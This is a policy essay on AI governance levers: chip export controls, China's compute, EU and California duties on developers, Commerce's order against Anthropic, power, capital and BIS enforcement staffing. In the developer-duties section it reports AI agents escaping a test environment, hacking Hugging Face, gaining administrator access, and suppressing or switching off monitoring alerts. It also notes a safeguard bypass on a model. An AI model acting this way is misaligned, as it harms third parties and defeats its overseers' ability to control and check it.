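Chip limits are worse at stopping the spread of a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, than at keeping one country ahead of another. Scher's figure of 60 times a year applies directly to this spread, because it measures how fast the compute needed to repeat a leader's results falls for other developers. He calls this catch-up progress and warns that progress at the frontier may be slower. Distillation helps followers much more than the developer in front, who has no stronger model to learn from.

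Officials could keep lowering the limit. But to offset a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a limit of 750 chips would have to fall to 125 after one year and about 21 after two. Three ordinary AI servers contain more than 21 chips. This is why Barnett wants to restrict research as well.

Chip limits only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use the delay to test new models for dangerous abilities and warn governments before others can build models with the same abilities. Developers could also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where attackers may have the advantage even against defenders with better models.

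To keep its lead, the leader needs only more compute than its rival. Even a small lead can bring most of the reward in trading or legal disputes, where AI models may compete directly. But some kinds of national rivalry also depend on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to find weaknesses in another country's power grid needs only a model good enough to find them. If the other country has a better model, that helps only if it has already used the model to fix those weaknesses. Using chip controls to protect American infrastructure from Chinese hackers therefore means trying to keep China's models below a fixed level, which chip limits do less well than preserving a lead.

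### The evidence from China

China is the largest case of AI developers working under a chip limit. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators and China about 4.6 million. American chips are also better, so the gap in compute would be larger than threefold. The projection leaves out smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rent abroad. It includes 1.9 million Nvidia H20 and B20 chips, which were made for the Chinese market, though Washington blocked the H20 for part of 2025.

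CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory. It thought China could probably match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors, but expected concentrating chips this way to fail by 2030 if a single run then needs millions. This supports chip limits more as a way to keep a lead in the long run than to hold China back now.

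Chinese-made chips could change this, but they are still scarce. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* from September 2026. If Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful, as Feith says, that is equivalent to roughly 20,000 to 32,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek wants the Huawei chips for running its models, and Chinese developers still rely mostly on Nvidia for training. Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, and says it will soon be able to connect up to 100,000 chips in one cluster to make up for each chip being weaker.

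Memory seriously constrains China's production of AI chips. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Since the United States restricted exports of advanced memory in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have bought more of it on the grey market, typically at several times the price paid elsewhere. The American rules clearly add to their costs, but so does a worldwide memory shortage, and the price rises don't show how much each contributes.

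Analysts expect Chinese firms to take most of their home market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives the highest figure, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also expects the two companies to dominate. Market share is a poor measure of how much compute China has, because Huawei's share could rise when Nvidia sells less, even if the total number of chips fell.

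Chinese AI companies say they lack chips, and Feith named leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have said so. A 2026 Asia Society commentary, which argues for tighter controls, reports that Chinese AI executives call computing power the one bottleneck on their ability to compete globally, but it doesn't name or quote them. Its evidence on how customers are affected is better. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, limited daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier number because its servers couldn't cope, and DeepSeek's service often slows down. ByteDance has also ordered more Chinese processors as its compute shortage has worsened.

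Executives have reasons to emphasise a shortage, since they want Washington to sell them chips and Beijing to support them. The sign-up limit and the slow service are stronger evidence, but only of a shortage of chips for serving customers, which a popular company can face anywhere. Zhipu and DeepSeek may still have had enough compute to train a good model.

DeepSeek's models are the best evidence that a developer can do well with less compute. Its R1 model rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the training cost, as even the Asia Society accepts. Epoch AI says that fast software progress, perhaps with a lot of distillation, makes it less surprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. A later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. On the earlier assumptions, 758 H100s could repeat that run in about six and a half months.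 A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for the run from a data centre whose suppliers would not need a licence. It would still have to pay for the experiments that came before the final run and for any help from stronger models.

Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to how far those developers are behind the leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months. A gap this small could mean that chips hardly matter, or that they matter a great deal but software improves so fast that a large shortage delays a developer by only a few months. For example, if the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 10 to 20 each year, a developer with a third of the leader's compute would be about four to six months behind. The small gap therefore doesn't prove that chip controls don't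 work, though people often take it as proof.

The evidence also doesn't show how much of China's success comes from better algorithms, distillation of American models, or chips that were smuggled, rented, or bought before the rules tightened. Each cause points to a different policy. Extra enforcement officers might help a lot if smuggling explains most of the success, but they won't help much if algorithms do. Outsiders can only guess at the causes because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for experiments or where their training data came from.

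Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could provide a better test. If large numbers arrive and the gap between Chinese and American models closes quickly, chips were probably holding Chinese developers back. If the gap hardly changes, other limits probably matter more. But Huawei's new chips are due at around the same time, so analysts would have to work out which chips caused any change.

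## What the other levers can and cannot do

Chip limits delay a rival, but they do little about a model that already exists or a careless developer at home. Those gaps justify putting effort into other levers only if those levers work. The table applies the same test to each lever as to chips, which is whether officials can find, withhold and measure the thing they want to control. It also lists who operates each lever and its results as of early December 2026.

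| Lever | Find | Withhold | Measure | Who operates it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New chips and large sites, yes; diverted chips, often late | Partly | Well at sale, poorly afterwards | BIS and allied governments | Scarcer, dearer chips in China; heavy smuggling |
| Developers' duties | The companies, yes; their conduct, mostly from their own reports | Regulators and courts can order changes | Compute and revenue, yes; conduct, no | European Commission, US states | EU questions to companies; a Californian lawsuit |
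| Access to hosted models | Yes, from the developer's accounts | Within hours, but crudely | No agreed unit of danger | Developers; Commerce once | One US order, lifted after 18 days |
| Model weights | No, once copied | Only before a leak or release | Poorly | Developers | No general US control in force |
| Power and data centres | Yes, if large | New sites, yes | Yes, in megawatts | States, utilities, grid operators | Texas pause on connections |
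| Capital | Large deals, yes | Partly | Yes, in dollars | US Treasury | Limits on US investment in Chinese AI |
| Researchers and methods | People, partly; methods, no | Barely | No | Immigration offices, universities, employers | Little beyond a brief ban on Anthropic's foreign staff |

There is little evidence on any lever except chips, partly because the others are new. BIS has controlled AI chips since 2022, while the EU's powers over developers were four months old.

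### Duties on developers

Regulators faced their first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating models in a supposedly isolated environment when its agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the account of California's later complaint in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Export controls on chips are irrelevant to such a case, because an American company was testing its own models.

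The European Union has the widest powers to respond. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

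So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

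On 6 November the office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reported similar escapes, asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, and a duty to report can't reveal incidents a company hasn't noticed.

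The AI Act may also have a gap where it matters most, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether it covers models that escape during testing. The Act mainly regulates products on the European market, and a model still in testing may not be one yet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in late November several European campaign groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims and to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that enforcement had not got far by then.

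California relied mainly on older law when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His two claims were unfair competition and public nuisance, which prosecutors can bring against almost any kind of business. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state also has a newer frontier AI statute, SB 53, which applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Penalties under SB 53 run up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025).

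California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and listed the safeguards it has added since July. No court has ruled on these claims.

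The fines may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, 80 losses of control would bring $400,000 in fines. The total could be much larger if the court counted differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The orders Bonta wants would matter more, since a judge could make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

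California's suit came just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, while BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after its agents visited. This comparison overstates California's advantage, because a complaint only opens a case and OpenAI had published some of the evidence itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state also says it can't tell how large the problem is because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions.

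OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request suggests that the law doesn't clearly require this now. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and audits under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028, so neither law has a record to judge yet.

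Audits would have someone other than the developer check the developer's claims, as the European letter wanted, but they may not be enough. Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An auditor who relied on the company's own logs would miss whatever those agents had hidden. The main federal commitment is an accord on internal controls that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September, which CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as voluntary.

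The EU and California both use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, so their laws share a weakness with chip limits. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, well below California's threshold. After about 15 months, the compute needed would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. This matters less here than in export control, because the largest developers keep training larger models and stay covered. The companies that escape the heaviest duties are smaller ones matching the previous year's models, which is a problem mainly if those models were dangerous.

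Some legal duties apply regardless of how much compute an AI system uses. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. On the same day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Ordinary computers can run many of these tools, so limits on advanced chips would not stop them. App stores and search engines are easier to regulate because there are few large ones, but a determined user can still get the software elsewhere.

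### Access to finished models

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

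Lawyers at Mayer Brown set out the two legal grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on these provisions.

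The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching off both models, because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Enforcing the order required no warehouse inspections. But it was meant for foreigners and also cut off Americans, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

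The dispute over the evidence shows how hard it is to measure what this lever controls. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said no developer can make a model fully resistant to such methods, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

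Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the risk down, and the government published neither its letter nor its evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Officials can tell whether a chip is controlled by looking up its TPP, but there is no agreed figure for how dangerous a model is, and outsiders cannot check a government's judgement when its evidence is secret.

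Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to the security commitments described earlier. Also on 26 June, another developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their names with officials. Washington had therefore gained some influence over releases without a new law. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can become a body of rules that nobody has debated in public.

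An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. BIS's earlier advice on remote access, which already complicates November's rule on rented chips, also counts against the directive. A broad ruling that remote access is not an export could therefore weaken both controls.

Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Such a law would have to specify what evidence justifies a block and who reviews it. It could also give companies time to build a system that checks who their users are, so the next order wouldn't have to cut off everyone.

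Checks on cloud customers extend chip controls to people who rent chips, and they apply regardless of which model the customer runs. They help against someone who needs thousands of chips, but very little against someone who rents eight for a weekend to run a model downloaded from the internet.

### Weights that leave the developer

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the weights stayed on computers under its control. DeepSeek couldn't do the same with R1, even if Beijing ordered it to, because people have already downloaded the weights. Officials can influence an open release only beforehand, by testing the model or persuading the developer to hold it back. After release, anyone who discovers a dangerous ability can only warn people and strengthen defences.

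Theft has the same result. Now that the Diffusion Rule has been repealed, protecting closed weights is mostly left to developers. Export law would be a poor defence against theft anyway, because thieves don't apply for licences. Governments can instead require good security and check that developers have it. Some of the EU's August questions were about how companies protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats.

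California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's internal systems and obtained administrator-level access to critical ones, according to IBTimes UK. If that is true, an outside thief with the same access might have been able to copy model weights, though nobody has alleged that the agents did so.

### Power and data centres

Electric power is the easiest lever to observe. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 128 megawatts before cooling. Connecting a load that size takes years of planning, and a utility has to know about it, so officials hear about large sites well before anyone trains a model there.

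Electricity records don't reveal small computing sites. The 758 H100s at the threshold of BIS's remote-access rule draw slightly less than one megawatt, and many factories use that much. One server with eight chips, enough to run many finished models, draws about as much as a few electric heaters. Electricity records could help inspectors find sites that train frontier models, but they would be nearly useless against misuse.

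In August 2026 Texas paused data-centre connections, showing that a state can stop construction without any AI law. But the authorities that decide such matters are responsible for reliable and affordable electricity, and they have no mandate to judge whether the next AI model is safe. The main Texas grid also lies within the state and mostly outside federal regulation, so the federal government couldn't simply take over a pause like this for its own AI policy.

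A halt to grid connections is crude because it treats a warehouse of video servers like a training cluster, and sites that already have power can carry on. Developers can also generate electricity on site or build in another state, so a halt in one state mostly changes where new clusters go unless other states copy it. A national halt would slow American developers without affecting China, which Feith considers strong in energy.

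Another Texas rule may be more useful to people who want to be able to stop AI development. A 2025 state law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their use when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. On the figures above, 75 megawatts would supply about 59,000 H100s. The law is meant for power shortages, but it shows that a government can require a large site to be able to shut down quickly. For an AI emergency, legislators would still have to decide who could give the order and on what evidence.

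### Capital

Large AI investments are easy to find because they are concentrated. In 2026 California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The money also helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives its government a reason not to cut off that investment.

American rules on capital are aimed at China. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models above 10^25 training operations, or above 10^24 if they train mainly on biological sequence data. Investors must notify the Treasury of some deals involving smaller models. Like chip policy, the rule depends on compute, so an investor has to find out how much a Chinese company used or plans to use. The rule can deny Chinese developers American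 money and business contacts, but Alibaba and ByteDance have their own large revenues, and Beijing can pay for projects it cares about. Investment limits therefore add rather little to chip controls.

### Researchers and methods

Governments can't count ideas the way they count visas. An engineer who changes jobs takes with her what she knows about which experiments failed, and customs has no record of it. US export controls also generally don't cover published research. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, mainly for commercial reasons, and that probably limits the spread of those methods more than any government rule does.

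The June order showed the drawbacks of controlling people when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks. Some of those employees presumably worked on the safeguards that worried the government. The National Law Review points out that customers faced a similar problem, since a foreign contractor might reach a controlled model through a company's internal tools. If such a rule lasted, employers would have to sort their staff by nationality, and some of the best researchers would go elsewhere.

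The United States has made this mistake before, with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 officials revoked his security clearance because they suspected him of communist sympathies. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. The case is extreme, but it shows how a policy meant to keep knowledge from a rival can send that rival a person who has it.

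Researchers may be more useful to governments as witnesses, because they see unsafe tests and missing safeguards before any regulator does. The AI Office has set up a secure channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. Protecting whistleblowers costs little and doesn't drive anyone abroad, and it could partly correct the weakness of laws that rely on companies' own reports.

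### Which levers reach further than chips

Legal duties are the only lever that applies broadly to unsafe conduct by domestic developers. They are slow and depend heavily on the companies' own reports, but no export officer could have learned what OpenAI's agents were doing in July. The EU's duties also cover foreign companies. A Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe comes under the AI Act regardless of how it got its chips, and the first requests went to some companies in Asia. The EU can't stop such a company from training a model in China, but it can set conditions on selling it in Europe.

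Controlling access is the fastest lever against misuse, but it only works while the developer still hosts the model. For open weights, that leaves rules on distributors and the kind of defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. These help against apps that most people get from a few large stores, but much less against someone who already has the model file and knows what they want to do with it.

Cloud checks, limits on electricity and investment rules mostly duplicate chip controls. All three affect developers who need a lot of hardware, and they become much less effective when developers need less. They can still be useful where they catch evasion that chip officers miss, as customer checks do when a company rents chips to get around the controls. But adding all three to chip controls would only give a government more ways to slow large training runs, and would not stop someone from misusing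 a small model.

This narrows the choice for the head of BIS, because model access is the only lever in the table, apart from chips, that both covers a new kind of risk and falls partly under BIS's own powers. The EU and California set the duties that would have applied to OpenAI's testing, and Congress has passed no federal equivalent. Even if BIS assigned 60 officers to examine models, it would have no authority over how a company tests them before release.

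## Whether scarce enforcement staff favour one lever or many

BIS could do little with authority over AI models without staff to enforce it, and it already has too few staff to enforce its chip controls. In fiscal year 2026, its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million to cover every product it controls. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement resources are "spread too thin". He asked for 669 positions and $301 million for fiscal 2027.

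### How many people BIS has

BIS had 403 funded positions across all its work in 2013 and 585 in 2024, according to GAO. Enforcement has grown faster than the rest of the agency since 2013.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |

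One law-firm summary, Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the enforcement request at about $255 million, well below Kessler's figure. The lower number may cover only spending that budget officials class as defence-related. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* put $158 million of its $192 million for enforcement in that category.

Funded positions can also go unfilled. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, reports that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024, which implies that about 430 remained. BIS hoped to bring in 100 people by July, which would have roughly replaced those who had left.

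The shortage is easiest to see abroad, where officers check what foreign buyers do with controlled goods. Kessler said BIS has 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wants 65. A lower figure, 11 export control officers, came up at a congressional hearing in February 2026. Kessler's wording is broader and may include staff who don't hold that title, though Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* uses the title for all 25. BIS may also have posted more people abroad during the year. Coverage is sparse on either count. Dorsey (2025), in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, found officers in nine foreign locations, with one person responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026 are in that officer's territory.

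Domestic agents are busy too, averaging 26 cases and another 19 leads each in mid-2025, according to BIS's 2026 request. If BIS filled all 669 positions and the total number of cases stayed the same, the average would fall to about 10 cases. Kessler thinks the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Even a tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 positions, so he is asking for much less than he says the job needs.

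### What Congress has paid for

Congress hasn't yet approved any of the 2027 increase, and it approved only part of the previous one. The administration asked for $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026. The House committee's bill matched that figure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee offered $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. BIS therefore got $44 million of the $112 million increase it wanted.

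The two committees are much closer this time. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* gives BIS the full $450 million, and a draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated 12 November, gives it about $414 million. If Congress again chooses an amount between the two, BIS will get at least 76% more than in 2026.

BIS will probably have to enforce its new remote-access rule for months with the budget it had before the rule existed. The House has passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law keeps agencies at roughly their 2026 budgets until 11 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that lawmakers expect another stopgap, and that the White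 House has suggested it last until 31 March. That would be halfway through the fiscal year, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, would by then be writing the final bills.

### What another officer costs

Kessler's request comes to $179 million for 370 additional enforcement positions, or about $480,000 each. That is far more than an agent's salary, so it presumably also covers costs such as offices, equipment, travel and foreign postings.

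Other budget figures give nearly the same cost per position. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* lists almost $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support staff, about $485,000 each. The remaining 57 positions, for analysts, cost roughly $475,000 each. The previous year's request was $106 million for 226 positions, or $469,000 each.

Each new position may cost BIS more than these prices. Between 2024 and 2026, its enforcement budget rose by $36 million and it added 52 positions, or nearly $700,000 per new position, although some of that money may have gone to existing staff. At the lower price, the 100 officers from the earlier example would cost about $48 million a year, a fifth of BIS's 2026 budget.

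### Whether fines show that enforcement works

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, he said agents bring in between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines each year. Kessler puts BIS's penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. The 2024 total was less than a fifth of that year's enforcement budget, far below Lutnick's range. If BIS spent about the same on enforcement in 2025, when its total budget was unchanged, that year's fines were nearly four times the cost, which is within his range. To match Lutnick's range, the 370 new positions would have to bring in between $537 million and $1.8 billion a year.

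A few cases account for most of the penalty money. BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, about $252 million of it in the Applied Materials settlement. Kessler's other examples are a $95 million penalty on Cadence and a $36 million penalty on Bosch, over microelectronics and automotive software that went to a company on the Entity List. His only example involving AI chips is the indictment over diverted servers, which hasn't produced a fine.

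Large fines can still deter companies. The maximum can be twice the value of the sales, so a company that earns a 50% margin on illegal sales would expect to lose money if more than a quarter of them ended in such a fine. Toolmakers with American factories and shareholders have good reason to worry about these fines, but a reseller in Malaysia with a rented office and no assets can close to avoid paying.

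Epoch AI's median estimate is that chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, while fines rose about twentyfold. This doesn't prove that the fines failed, since the Cadence penalty came halfway through 2025 and the Applied Materials settlement only in 2026, and smugglers take time to react. But rising fines are weak evidence that fewer chips are reaching China, and they could mislead Congress about where to put officers. An agency that has to justify its budget by revenue will prefer cases against rich American exporters to those against shell companies, even if the shell companies move more chips.

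### The licence queue

BIS also needs staff to decide who may buy chips legally, and critics say this work has slowed. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that licence applications took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She added that BIS processed 20% fewer applications than its average for 2019 to 2023.

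The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* confirms the 62-day figure and gives a total of about 30,500 applications. It puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of the slowdown came before the current administration took office. Warren blames the slowdown partly on the loss of roughly 20% of staff. That figure is for the whole Commerce Department, but BIS's own loss was almost the same. She also contradicts herself on the Entity List, saying that BIS had added nobody since October 2025 and then asking why it had made only four additions in 2026. She apparently confused additions with the four rule notices BIS issued that year.

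Staff losses aren't the only reason BIS processed fewer applications. Someone familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that a 43-day government shutdown contributed, and that companies submitted 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024. Licensing officers also stopped work for months early in 2025 on orders from their superiors. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles about 120 applications each working day, so spending five minutes on each would take him ten hours. He surely doesn't read them all, and the person familiar with BIS's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog. But if decisions wait for one or two senior officials, hiring more staff below them won't shorten the queue much.

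The average also leaves out the worst delays, because it covers only applications BIS has finished. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, found in a member survey that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Most respondents said similar applications used to take one to three months. Exporters have an interest in complaining because they want faster approvals, but data from the Semiconductor Industry Association also show delays. Its members waited 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, even for chips going to allies such as Canada and Japan.

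### What the November rule adds

The remote-access rule gives BIS three new jobs: deciding on licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, reading monthly reports from exempt suppliers, and handling applications from existing data centres that serve Chinese customers. There may be few applications compared with 30,500, but each takes more work than one for a routine sale, because the officer has to find out who rents the machines and whether several sites operate as one.

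The data centres' 90-day deadline, 17 February 2027, is very tight because BIS may take 90 days over each case. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, BIS has nine days for a first look, other departments then have 30 days to give their views, and disagreements go up through two committees. BIS could therefore lawfully wait until the last day to answer an operator that applied on the first. At the 2025 average of 62 days, an operator must apply by 17 December to get an answer in time. At the 76 days that chip companies reported, it had to apply by 3 December. A government shutdown after 11 December could delay the answers further.

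Most of the money BIS wants wouldn't help with this. The 2027 request would add 290 agents to investigate violations, and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that nothing in the request addresses the licence backlog. The request does include 38 engineers, who would make technical assessments and licensing determinations to support enforcement cases. The 57 new analysts may be disproportionately useful for chips, because they could do the kind of record-matching that raised questions about Megaspeed.

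Companies may also need more help to follow the rule, because suppliers themselves have to check data centres' customers. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observes that the Commerce Department has focused more on enforcement while talking to industry less. Answering an exporter's questions beforehand would take much less of BIS's time than handling a misreading of the rule as another case, for an agent who may already have 26 cases.

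### Why a small agency might concentrate

BIS has lost many of the people who could train new staff. Bloomberg reports that ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration, the unit that handles licences, have changed hands since the start of 2025. Nine of the senior officials who left had been at BIS for a decade or more, and the director of semiconductor licensing also left. An office that worked with allies on export controls is empty. A recruit assigned to chips will have few experienced colleagues to learn from, and one assigned to examine AI models would have almost none.

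BIS has already given a separate subject to a small team. Its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services handles foreign technology in American supply chains. The office had about 85 people when President Trump returned to office, and about half have since left or been pushed out. Kessler says it is now "heavily focused" on a single rule, which bans Chinese and Russian software and hardware from passenger cars. A team that loses half its staff may be able to maintain one rule, but it has no one left to start another. Model examiners would probably form a team of about that size or smaller.

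The case for specialists also applies to foreign postings. With 25 people to cover the whole world, BIS has too few to assign officers solely to chip resellers in many countries, though with 65 it might be able to do so in a few.

Congress could help a small enforcement staff without adding to it. In February 2026, David Peters, the head of export enforcement, asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten. Fewer of the old cases in an agent's backlog would then expire.

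### Why other levers need not take BIS's staff

BIS now works on much besides chips. In addition to the car rule, it investigates whether imports threaten national security. It does this under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, the legal basis for many of the President's tariffs. Kessler counts more than a dozen such investigations since 2025, into goods including steel, medicines and lumber. Export Administration, which handles licensing, also does this work. The 2027 request includes about $20 million for 40 more tariff analysts and $11.7 million for the 38 engineers. Moving the tariff work elsewhere could let BIS do more about chips without taking anything from other AI levers.

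Most of the other levers also don't use BIS's staff, since the European Commission, the US Treasury and the states run them. If California hires another lawyer for the OpenAI case, that doesn't reduce BIS's 299 enforcement positions. These bodies deal with far fewer companies, too. At BIS's cost per position, 50 examiners would come to about $24 million a year. That would be enough to place five to ten people at each of the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan think build frontier systems, whereas adding 50 people to BIS would increase its enforcement staff by a sixth. Technical specialists might well cost more than export agents, but the comparison suggests that a modest sum buys more oversight where there are few firms to watch.

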